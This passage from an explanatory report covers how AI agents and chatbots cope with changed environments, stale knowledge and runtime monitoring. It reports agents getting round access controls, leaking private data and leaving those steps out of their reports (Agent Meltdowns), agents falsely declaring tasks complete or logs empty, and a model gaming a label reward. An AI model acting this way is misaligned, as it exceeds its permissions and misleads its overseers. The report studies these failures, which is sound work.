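| Grok-4.20 | March 2026 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
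| Mistral-Large-3 | December 2025 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on every task set after the environment changed. A model's performance on the original tasks was a poor predictor of its performance after the change. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change and twelve points lower after it.

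The researchers also ran a version in which the instructions state exactly what has changed but give no advice about what to do. This gives three success rates for each model: base (the original task), novel (the altered task) and disclosed (the altered task with the change announced). From these they define

adaptation gap = base − novel

disclosure gain = disclosed − novel

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

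On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 succeeds in 97.0 per cent of runs in the original environment and 74.5 per cent when the environment is changed without notice, so its adaptation gap is 22.5 points. Suppose, for illustration, that it succeeded in 91 per cent of runs when the instructions announced the change. Its disclosure gain would be 91 − 74.5 = 16.5 points, and its recovery fraction would be 16.5 / 22.5, or about 73 per cent. The other 6 points of the gap would remain even when the instructions announce the change.

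Telling the models about the change recovered between 59.2 and 82.1 per cent of the lost success on this set, with an average of 71.7 per cent across the seven models. That range implies that GPT-5.5 would score between 88 and 93 when told about the change. An operator who knows about a change can therefore prevent most of the loss by adding a sentence to the instructions, but this doesn't help with changes the operator doesn't know about.

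The adaptation gap can be misleading when models differ greatly in skill, because a model that seldom succeeds has few successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 had similar gaps of 14.3 and 12.4 points, but Mistral-Large-3 lost two-thirds of its successes, while Kimi-2.6 lost only about a sixth.

The figures also do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. AGNI keeps a change only if it defeats the original solution, so the novel score shows how often an agent recovers after something it relied on has gone wrong. The changes target GPT-5.5's habits, which counts against it, but AGNI also dropped every change that GPT-5.5 could never overcome, which counts in its favour. The targeting carried over to the other models, which touched the changed component in at least 90.7 per cent of their runs on altered tasks.

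GPT-5.5 rated how plausible each of the 345 changes was on a scale of 1 to 5, and 72 per cent scored 4 or 5. This is weak evidence that the changes are realistic, because GPT-5.5 also designed them.

### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

A model could lose those 22.5 points because it never notices the change, or because it notices and responds badly. To distinguish between the two, the researchers had GPT-5.5 read every run on the altered Endless Terminals tasks and mark how far the agent got. Two of the models recognised that something was wrong equally often but differed after that.

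| Share of runs on altered tasks in which the agent ... | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| recognises that something is unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| identifies the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| changes its method and gets past the obstacle | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| completes the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

In roughly 25% of runs, Grok-4.20 recognised a problem but never found its cause, so better detection would not have helped. Singh and colleagues are right, at least for Grok-4.20, to conclude that the gap doesn't depend only on whether agents recognise the change.

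This is less clearly right for GPT-5.5, which nearly always found the cause and got past the obstacle once it noticed that something was wrong. It noticed nothing in about 19% of runs and failed in about 25%, so most of its failures probably came from not noticing the change. As models get better at repairing their plans, failure to notice changes may again become their main weakness.

Some of the difference between the two models may come from their reasoning settings. Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning, while GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, and the judge relied partly on each agent's written reasoning. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's effort from low to high increased its success on altered tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent. More reasoning did not help every model, though, as Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

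An agent that changes its method seems to benefit from first identifying the cause of the problem. When GPT-5.5 identified the cause and then changed its method, it completed the task 96 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when it changed its method without identifying the cause. For Grok-4.20 the figures were 64 and 20 per cent. Some of the difference may arise only because problems with obvious causes tend to be easier to fix.

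In one altered task, an agent saw evidence of the change but drew the wrong conclusion. The task was to count the lines containing each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO in a set of log files. AGNI stored the same text in a different encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" finds nothing and gives no error message. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, looked at the raw bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported that the logs contained none of the three words. The search program had worked as specified, and a person reading that report would have believed the system had logged no errors.

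### Changes in the middle of a task

AGNI alters the environment before the agent starts, whereas *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) alters it while the agent is working. In a typical case, prices change while an agent is buying the cheapest flight, so the ticket it has chosen is no longer the cheapest. Some changes make the task impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user.

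Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the best model tested, completed 35.39 per cent of the benchmark's 227 tasks. This figure isn't comparable with AGNI's, because it includes failures unrelated to the change. Four models were also tested on unchanging versions of the tasks, and all four did better on those. The models ranked differently on the two versions, which agrees with AGNI's finding that ordinary skill is a poor predictor of how well a model handles change.

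Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and identified three common failures. Agents kept acting on the old state of the world, misread the cause of the problem, or made a repair without checking whether it had worked. All three failures also appear in AGNI's examples, where nothing changed during the run.

Agents that act on the old state often repeat a command that has stopped working. In one AGNI task, a standard program for running things in the background fails to launch a server. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini kept trying to start the server with that program until it failed the task. In another, it read the log, started the server without the program and passed.

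In one run of an AGNI task, GPT-OSS-120B misidentified why an installation failed. The task was to repair a tool that installs software packages, and the altered environment included a setting that stops the tool from searching for packages. The model restored the tool and found that installation still failed. Without looking at the settings, it attributed the failure to an incompatible version of Python and reported that the repair was complete.

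Even GPT-5.5 failed because it skipped a final check. It built a web service, confirmed that the program file existed, and then stopped. The service could not start because an inherited setting pointed it to a missing database script. Launching it once would have revealed this. Testing the finished work is good practice in any environment, and it also catches false assumptions that the agent has never thought about.

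### When the only sign is a worse result

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on changes that are harder to detect than a blocked command, which produces an error message. An agent sees several readings, such as those from a factory, and chooses one of four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines how well each action scores, and the agent can invent as many test cases as it likes to learn the rule. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. One reading that mattered stops mattering, a new one takes its place, and another reverses its effect. A high temperature that used to call for a stronger response might now call for a weaker one. The agent can find this out only from its scores or from further tests.

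Six of the eight models had learned the original rule well enough to clearly beat random choice. Their accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after the change, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100. At the end, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

To measure whether agents understood the change, the researchers asked them to describe the rule before it and again at the end. They scored the differences between the two descriptions, adding points for real changes and subtracting them for false ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the eight models, with 63.68 out of 100, and GPT-6 Sol scored 47.56. Both models date from 2026. Across all the models, the two descriptions were identical in 36.3 per cent of eligible episodes. Agents also noticed more easily that a new reading mattered than that a familiar one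 had reversed.

Requiring the agents to run more tests raised the average number of distinct tests from 33.9 to 53.8, but accuracy fell by 2 points. Wang and colleagues infer that agents choose uninformative tests, although they did not measure the quality of the tests directly. The benchmark normally deletes the agents' record of past cases and their own choices, leaving only the scores. When the agents could keep this record, accuracy rose by 9.4 points on average. An operator can let an agent keep its log, so the deletion is an artificial handicap, and the low recognition scores may overstate the problem in practice.

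Much of the difference between this result and AGNI's probably comes from how visible the effects of the changes were. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised about 80 per cent of changes that mostly caused errors or strange output. When the only sign is a lower score, an agent has to work out whether the environment has changed or it has just been unlucky. Yin and Du (2026) point out in *GLOVE* that no method that learns from experience can detect a change that affects neither the agent's observations nor any later feedback.

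Yin and Du studied agents that store past experience and look it up later. A simple agent using GPT-4o (2024) completed 85 per cent of online shopping tasks. After the researchers changed how the shop worked, the agent completed none, slightly worse than the 5 per cent the same model completed without a memory. Under their remedy, the agent repeats an action when the result contradicts its memory, then replaces the old record with the new result. This brought its success rate back to 85 per cent. GPT-4o is an old model, but the failure doesn't depend on the model being weak.

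An old record can also prevent the agent from collecting the evidence against it. In a grid game, one change put a hole below a square, and the agent learned not to move down from there. A later change made the move safe again, but an agent that always kept its latest experience never tried it in 381 actions, so it never discovered the change. HAKUTO-R's filter had the same weakness, since it discarded the only readings that could have corrected it. Deliberately trying the action again can correct the record, but that is risky if the action deletes a database. For such cases, Yin and Du have the agent set the doubtful memory aside and wait for evidence from its normal work, which took longer but still worked.

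### Success by exhaustive search

Some newer models reliably recover from a change without working out what happened. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave 28 tools meaningless names, so agents had to try each tool to learn what it did. Between tasks, they rotated the names of seven tools, so that each tool took the next one's name.

An agent that remembers the old names can find the tool it needs by following the circle of renamed tools. Suppose it calls the name that used to read files and gets a tool that lists folders instead. The folder tool must no longer have its old name, so the agent calls that name next, and continues this way until it reaches the file reader. This takes at most six extra calls.

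Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) completed all 20 of its five-task episodes with these swaps, but it needed an average of 194 actions per episode, 78 more than when the names didn't change. Following the circle would have added only about 17 calls per episode, or 4.25 for each of the four swaps. The comparison is a little unfair, because following the circle requires a complete list of the old names, and the agent had successfully used only about 22 of the 28 tools before the first swap. Even so, Toh and colleagues found that neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) consistently used this method. When the researchers added random failures and time limits to the swaps, Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes.

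Success rates alone don't show this difference. Trying every tool was harmless here because the unfamiliar tools could only look things up. On a real system, an unfamiliar tool might delete files or send messages, and an agent that tries every tool would do that damage while completing the task.

### Training agents for changed environments

Ordinary training does little to improve adaptation. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B (2025), a small open model, on 8,000 unaltered tasks by rewarding it for success. On Endless Terminals, its base score rose from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent, but its novel score rose only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent. The adaptation gap therefore widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points, which a developer tracking only the base score would have missed.

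Replacing half the training tasks with altered ones worked better. The novel score reached 29.5 per cent when the model trained on the original and altered versions of the same tasks, and the base score rose slightly to 59.8. The researchers then had the model label each command's purpose as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels raised the novel score to 37.9 per cent and the base score to 64.3.

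Rewarding the labels themselves worked less well. One scheme gave the model a small bonus for trying a new fix after a failure, provided it had labelled a step as diagnosing or revising. The model went from promptly adding such a label after 31.5 per cent of failures to doing so after 88.2 per cent, but its novel score fell to 25.1 per cent and its commands failed more than twice as often. The scheme rewarded the label and the attempt whether or not the diagnosis was correct, so the model learned to produce more labels and more attempts.

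The held-out tasks in this experiment came from the same pipeline as the training tasks, so the results on them probably overstate the benefit of the training. On tasks from TB-Lite, a separate source, the novel score rose only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent. The result is promising evidence that developers can train agents for changed environments, but it doesn't show that such training prepares an agent for a kind of change that nobody thought to include.

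Hui and colleagues (2025) edited example runs to remove blind retries and wrong diagnoses and to include a final check, then trained the even smaller Qwen3-4B on them. Its overall score rose from 10.57 to 25.11 per cent, and further training brought it to 27.17, still well below Claude Opus 4.6. On the impossible tasks, where the right response is to tell the user, its score rose from 10 to about 61 per cent. This improvement is useful provided that the model hasn't also learned to give up on tasks it could finish.

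### From failed tasks to damage

None of the experiments so far measures harm. An agent that fails to save a file disappoints its user but may damage nothing, and an agent may do damage on the way to succeeding. AGNI counts restoring write access to the read-only folder as a success. If an administrator had locked the folder to protect its contents, restoring access would be a breach, but AGNI's test would still count it as a success. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that completing a task may involve harmful actions or break operational constraints.

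Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents simple tasks and added an ordinary, unannounced error, such as a missing file, a web page that no longer exists, or a file that the agent has no permission to read. There was no attacker. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (about 65 per cent), the agent responded with at least one step that the researchers classed as a medium or high risk to security, privacy or safety, such as getting round access controls, disclosing private material or contacting strangers. The agents left about half of these steps out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without an error, the researchers found one medium-risk step and no high-risk steps.

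The control runs are strong evidence that the error triggered the behaviour. The 65 per cent figure needs more caution because it includes steps that an agent planned or attempted but did not complete. A language model did the classifying. It agreed closely with human experts, but a different model agreed only 82 per cent of the time on whether a run contained any risky step. The severity grades describe risk rather than actual harm, since the agents worked in isolated test environments with little to damage.

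Many of these tasks were impossible as set, so the right response was to stop or ask. AGNI's tasks always have a solution, so persistence helps. The agents that adapted better in AGNI took 1.4 to 2.2 extra turns on altered tasks, while the weaker ones took less than one. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, runs with risky steps were longer than other runs that had met an error. Both results would make sense if persistence helps an agent recover when a solution exists but leads it to overstep when none does. Limiting the number of steps would prevent some of the harm, but a preliminary analysis found that it also made the agents much less useful.

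Newer models may complete more altered tasks without becoming safer. Jha and colleagues compared OpenAI models from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and found that five of the 13 kinds of risky behaviour became steadily more common as capability grew. They ran fewer trials on these models than on GPT-5 (August 2025), their main subject, and call the trend only an indication.

AGNI covers 345 changes but does not record what the agents damaged. The rebuilt iCloud case, in which agents destroyed files, comes closer to measuring damage, but it covers only one hazard in a few sessions.

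## Chat models that answer from a world that has moved on

A chat model that answers from memory gets no signal that a fact has changed, because it doesn't look anything up. Its answer reads the same whether the fact is current or two years old. An agent working at a command line, by contrast, often gets an error message or a strange result when something it relied on has changed.

### Cutoff, date and search

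A language model stores what it learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the weights stay the same until the developer trains the model again. People may use the model for a year or more in the meantime. During that time it can get the date or the news only from text in the conversation, and the product around the model has to supply that text. The product can put the date in a system prompt, instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

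Most chat products can search the web, but they don't do it for every question. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University explains why in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Live search takes a lot of computing power and slows the answer, so an automated routing step uses the question's wording and context to decide whether to search. The companies do not disclose how this step works.

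Whether a model should search depends on how much time has passed since its cutoff. Suppose that one in ten facts of a certain kind, such as who holds an office, changes each year. Fifteen months after the cutoff, the chance that a remembered fact has changed is 1 − 0.9^1.25, or about 12 per cent. A model that treats its cutoff date as the present would put that chance at zero and have no reason to search.

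Models tend to place the present near their training cutoff. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) estimated what year models treat as current, first from the year a model declares and then from the year implied by associations in the language it learned from. For models trained to follow instructions, both estimates fell within a year of the end of their later training data. The researchers tried prompting, further training and editing the weights directly, but none of these methods moved both years forward at once. A developer can easily get a model to state the right year, but the associations from its original training may still point to the old one.

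Supplying the date still helps. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which a model gives an outdated fact although its weights also contain the newer one. A single line stating the date led the model to give the newer fact in 61 to 81 per cent of these cases. But stating the date cannot make a model recall facts from after its training cutoff.

Developers might instead try to write new facts into the weights as they arise. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Engram Injection*, using a small model and 62 pairs of questions, one asked before a fact changed and one after. The model answered none of the pairs correctly with either of two methods that stored the facts in small sets of added weights. It answered 59 pairs correctly when its prompt contained the full dated history, and all 62 when software retrieved four dated records for it. A larger model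 might do better with added weights, but for now looking up a dated record is the more dependable way to get a current answer.

It is harder to establish how often models choose to look things up. In April 2026 Anthropic tested two Claude models on more than 200 questions about the US midterm elections, each in three wordings. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92 per cent of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95 per cent. The three sample questions that Anthropic published all mention the 2026 midterms, which makes it clear that fresh information is needed, whereas a voter might ask only "What ID do I need?" The test also did not measure whether the models' answers were right. Agents have been found to misjudge when elapsed time calls for a new lookup, according to work by Cheng and colleagues cited in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*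 (2026).

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation might have caused confusion. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise and said such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

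Two other chatbots did better. Claude first said it had no such information and then searched the web, and Google's Gemini confirmed the capture. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also credits both with getting the news right.

Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge ends at its cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a cutoff of September 2024. Marcus had similarly told Barrett that language models on their own are "inevitably stuck in the past".

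The Tow Center rejected that verdict. On 5 January its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. They called this a "product defect" because the companies advertise search as the way their products stay current.

The second test does not quite prove that the decisions were inconsistent, because by 5 January far more had appeared about the raid and OpenAI may have changed something in between. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading Barrett's query and thought OpenAI had already patched the problem. But the Tow Center is right on its main point, that the cutoff explains why the weights lacked the news but not why a product with web search answered without searching.

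The lift questions have different answers for the model and the product. A denial from the model alone would have been true in September 2024. It became false because it relied on the assumption that nothing relevant had happened since, which anyone could have checked. This resembles the lift controller that still relies on an 8-inch stopping distance. The product fits the pattern less well. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and few questions could have needed a search more than this one. On that reading, the routing step did not work as specified, so the episode is only partly a case of correct execution.

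Even without a search, ChatGPT could have accurately said that it couldn't know whether the event had happened, instead of denying it. Its training text ended in September 2024, so it had no evidence about January 2026. Anthropic had faced this problem in the summer of 2024, when France called a snap election after Claude's training data ended in April. It responded by stating the cutoff date in the model's system prompt and in an election banner for users. This lets people know that an answer may be out of date, but not what has changed.

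Perplexity's failure had a different explanation. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore used less computing power on the answer, which could then rely on old data. This kind of check works worst when a surprising claim is true, because the surprise reduces the effort put into verifying it. HAKUTO-R's computer treated its rangefinder similarly.

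### Why developers teach models to resist false premises

Developers have good reasons to want models that challenge false claims. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that ten leading chatbots made false claims in 35 per cent of their answers to news prompts in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). A year later, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Gemini, for example, traced one claim to a Russian disinformation campaign.

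A model that has learned to resist false claims relies on most startling claims being false, and that can change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about startling claims on an ordinary day, 20 about true claims and 980 about false ones. Then a president is captured, and of the next 1,000 questions, 900 are about the capture and 100 are about false claims.

The chatbot could accept every claim, reject every claim, or search and accept only what established news outlets report. Suppose the search finds such reports for 95 per cent of true claims and 0.1 per cent of false ones.

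| Rule | Wrong answers on the ordinary day | Wrong answers on the day of the capture |
|---|---|---|
| Believe every claim | 980 | 100 |
| Deny every claim | 20 | 900 |
| Search, then decide | About 2 | About 45 |

Denying everything is 98 per cent accurate on the ordinary day and 10 per cent accurate on the day of the capture, although the rule has not changed. Believing everything is 2 per cent accurate on the ordinary day and 90 per cent accurate on the day of the capture. A developer would need to know in advance which kind of day it was to choose well between the two. Searching does better on both days because it provides evidence about the particular claim. On the day of the capture, the chatbot could also accurately tell the remaining 45 people that it had found no confirmation.

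The advantage depends on how reliable the search results are. If the search wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of false claims, it would produce 49 + 1 = 50 wrong answers on the ordinary day, more than flat denial does. This can happen where reliable reporting is scarce. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a group that studies disinformation and extremism, cites earlier ISD research showing that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting topics with little authoritative information. By contrast, every major news outlet covers the capture of a president within hours.

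Tests can make the problem worse. If every claim in a test is false, a model that denies everything gets full marks, and a developer who trains towards that score is training the model for ordinary days, when startling claims are false. Adding true, startling claims about events after the training cutoff would penalise denying everything. The developer would then have to run the test with search switched on, since no model could get those claims right from memory.

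### Out-of-date answers about how to vote

Changes to voting rules get much less publicity than a military raid. ISD points out that the rules differ between states, and often between counties, and may change from one election to the next. Suppose a state moves its voter registration deadline from 15 days before an election to 30 days before. For the midterms of 3 November 2026, the deadline would be 4 October instead of 19 October. Someone who asks a chat model on 1 October and gets the old date, which was correct when the model's training data ended, may plan to register on 12 October, eight days too late.

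Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a large test of such answers. The firm Dewey Digital took questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), the nonprofit reported that 13.9 per cent of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. The testers judged that 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or go on the wrong day.

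Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of these questions, the other four must have given wrong or outdated answers about 7 per cent of the time on average.

Some of these errors are ordinary mistakes rather than correct execution. The 13.9 per cent includes both rules that were once true and claims that were never true, such as a polling date that a model made up. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes another study, in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, but that figure also counts answers that merely left something out. ISD collected 2,400 answers for ten states that it chose partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change. Choosing such states helps find outdated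 answers, but it overstates how often the average voter would receive one.

Claude's error rate is surprising because Anthropic found in April that its models searched for more than nine in ten election questions. The two tests used different questions, and the model may have searched less often when the wording gave no hint of a date. It may also have searched and found an old page, or misread a current one. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes a study commissioned by The New York Times, in which Google's AI summaries cited sources that did not support their claims in 37 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The study used general questions rather than election questions, but it shows that searching does not guarantee an accurate answer.

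Declining to answer avoids giving voters a wrong deadline, but it still leaves them without the right one unless the chat model points to an official source. In the nonprofit's test, 14 per cent of the English voting questions and 32 per cent of the same questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no response.

### Safeguards that only some users get

The accuracy of an answer also depends on how people reach the model. Some use the developer's website or app, and others use a program another company built on the same model.

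A developer interface, or API, lets another company's program send text straight to the model. In April, Anthropic said that its own website, Claude.ai, adds a system prompt to every conversation with the same model and shows a banner that sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with current information. The model can search the web only if web search is enabled. A program that calls the model through the API has only what its builder chose to add, which may be none of these.

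The developer interface is therefore a changed environment, even though the weights are identical. The company that makes a model may accept the model's weak memory for election dates because the company's own website will show a banner and run a search. That reasoning fails when the model answers inside another organization's voter-information app. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes official voting data built into ChatGPT, but an outside company that uses an OpenAI model should not assume that the data comes with it.

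A test of chatbots measures each model together with the interface the testers used. A grader who reads only the text of an answer would give no credit for a banner beside it, so a website may protect voters somewhat better than its scores suggest. Results from a developer interface matter even if the website does much better, because other companies build products on that interface and their users need correct dates too.

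ChatGPT's voting data addresses the cause more directly than a banner does. It comes from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote, which compiles the rules with state and local officials and monitors changes throughout the election period. The model therefore no longer has to rely on its training or choose among web pages. OpenAI announced on 20 October that the data was available across the United States, so some of the October answers in the nonprofit's test may have come too early to benefit. This method works for subjects that have a maintained official record, but breaking news has none.

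### How much harm a wrong answer does

A single outdated answer usually does little damage. Anyone who doubted ChatGPT about Maduro could open a news site and see that the capture had happened. But ChatGPT's answer also blamed misinformation, which made the error worse by giving people a reason to distrust accurate reports. The Tow Center's researchers worry that such confident denials will persuade users that someone has manipulated them. The concern is reasonable, but they did not measure how users reacted.

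A wrong deadline can make someone miss the chance to vote, and nobody can correct that afterwards. Demand for answers peaks when there is least time to check them. In mid-October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that 0.51 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai in a one-week sample were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

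If 100,000 people had asked voting questions and received answers like those in the nonprofit's October sample, about 5,900 answers could have misled them. Fewer people would have lost a vote, because some would have checked the answer, already voted, or remembered the right date. None of the tests measured how many people lost a vote.

The errors are also correlated. A model with an old deadline in its weights can give the same wrong date to everyone in the county who asks, whereas neighbours who give each other voting advice from memory make different mistakes and may correct one another. The robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout were also prone to correlated failures.

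Central control also makes repair easier. A company that learns of an error can correct it for all its users within hours, as OpenAI apparently did with the news about Maduro. But someone has to notice the error first. Millions of people knew that Maduro had been captured, and a journalist was checking the answers the same day. When a county changes its registration deadline, only its election office and a few local reporters may know the new date. People who ask a chat model for the deadline don't already know it, so they are unlikely to notice if the answer is out of date.

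## When a system should detect that it is out of envelope

When users can't be expected to notice a change, either the system has to detect it or somebody has to watch for it. A detector's false alarms interrupt work that was going well.

### Monitoring assumptions, inputs and outcomes

The most direct monitor checks a named assumption. An agent can test whether a folder is writable before it saves a file, and a robotaxi company can ask the electricity utility which districts have power. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in its definition of an agent's "skill". Each skill has an applicability condition, a yes-or-no test of whether the procedure suits the agent's current observations and goal.

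In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with declared limits, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way. Engineers can verify each such rule separately. But the declared conditions also included clear daylight, and the monitor couldn't check that because the image data came with no record of the weather. This kind of monitor also misses changes in any condition that nobody listed or that the system has no sensor for.

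A monitor can instead flag inputs that look unlike the training data, which requires the data but no list of assumptions. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of every training image, including its brightness and amount of edge detail, and rejected new images with extreme values. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains how this differs from checking declared limits. The declared operating domain of a car built for Europe excludes Chinese traffic signs but includes rare European ones, even though the car's software may have seen too few examples of those to recognise them.

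The remaining option is to monitor outcomes, such as a surge in alerts or in requests for help. The robot monitor Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks for erratic movement and for consistent movement that makes no progress. Monitoring outcomes can reveal a change that nobody foresaw, but only after it has had some effect. That delay is acceptable when a robot stalls in front of a cupboard, but it makes monitoring useless when the effect is a deleted database.

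Dario and colleagues also tried a monitor that compares the model's internal values with those typical of correct detections. They ran all their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images, and the model made an error on 20.2 per cent of them. The table gives shares of all 2,212 images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Declared limits | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 15.0% |
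| Model's internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The monitors mostly caught different errors, so combining them made sense. The combination still missed about half of the errors and needlessly discarded nearly a third of the images, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system. Their monitors were deliberately simple, and more sophisticated ones may do better.

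A second test used corrupted images. With medium blur, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, including the 57.9 per cent that the model had handled correctly. Whether that is a good result depends on the consequences of rejecting an image.

### When stopping is worth it

Let p be the probability that the system is out of envelope, H the harm from carrying on if it is, and C the cost of stopping if it isn't. Carrying on has an expected cost of pH, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Stopping is therefore the better choice when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

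p > C / (C + H).

If a crash is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the system should stop once p, the probability that it has left its envelope, exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. It can therefore be right to stop even when the system is probably still inside its envelope.

The same rule applies to checks that are much less disruptive than stopping. Suppose that previewing a "destroy" command takes 10 seconds, and that a mistaken deletion takes a site down for 24 hours, as it did at DataTalks.Club. Counting only the lost time, the preview is worth running if the chance of a wrong target exceeds 10 / (10 + 86,400), or about 1 in 8,600. An agent that hasn't opened the state file can rarely be confident that the chance is lower than that.

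The formula assumes that stopping prevents all the harm. If stopping while out of envelope does some harm D of its own, the threshold becomes

p > C / (C + H − D).

With C = 1, H = 99 and D = 90, the system should wait until p reaches 10 per cent before stopping. If D is as large as H, stopping never helps, however high p is. Ariane 5's guidance units were in that position, since shutting them down lost the rocket. A lander halfway through its descent can't stop, so HAKUTO-R's computer could only choose which altitude to rely on.

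A gentler fallback lowers both C and D. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a study of driverless vehicle design, cites research showing that when and how a vehicle stops affects safety after a fault. It argues against treating a vehicle as either working or not working. For example, a car with a failing sensor might drive slowly to the next exit, which is safer than stopping in a fast lane.

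C rises when many units stop at once. Suppose a lone car's needless stop does 1 unit of harm, and each car already standing nearby adds 0.1 because traffic has fewer ways round. With 200 cars standing, the next needless stop does 21 units of harm, and the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 21 / (21 + 99) = 17.5 per cent. A car that applies the rule using only its own surroundings will stop far too readily, as happened in San Francisco. The operator knows how many cars are standing, so it should set the threshold for the whole fleet and raise it as that number grows.

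### Why most alarms can be false

The rule needs a probability, p, but a monitor usually gives only an alarm. How much an alarm should raise p depends on how rare exits from the envelope are.

Suppose a system leaves its envelope once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor detects 95 per cent of exits and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary hours. A million hours of operation contain 100 exits, which produce 95 true alarms. The other 999,900 hours produce about 9,999 false ones. So 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94 per cent, are real.

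This monitor would make no difference in the example where the system should stop once the probability of an exit reaches 1 per cent. An alarm raises that probability almost a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.94 per cent, which is still below the threshold, so the system should carry on. The monitor becomes useful if a crash is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, because the threshold is then 0.1 per cent.

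Catching more exits barely helps here, because a detector that caught every exit but had the same false-alarm rate would produce 100 true alarms instead of 95. To make half of the alarms real, the designers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,500 hours. They could also add a second monitor with the same accuracy and act only when both raise an alarm. If the two err independently, about 47 per cent of the joint alarms are real, but the pair misses nearly 10 per cent of exits instead of 5. Two monitors that use the same camera image are unlikely to err independently.

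Hospitals have the same difficulty with warnings about patients. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model found that the model detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that 12 per cent of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alerts for each true one. With so many false alerts, staff have good reason to respond more slowly.

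### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

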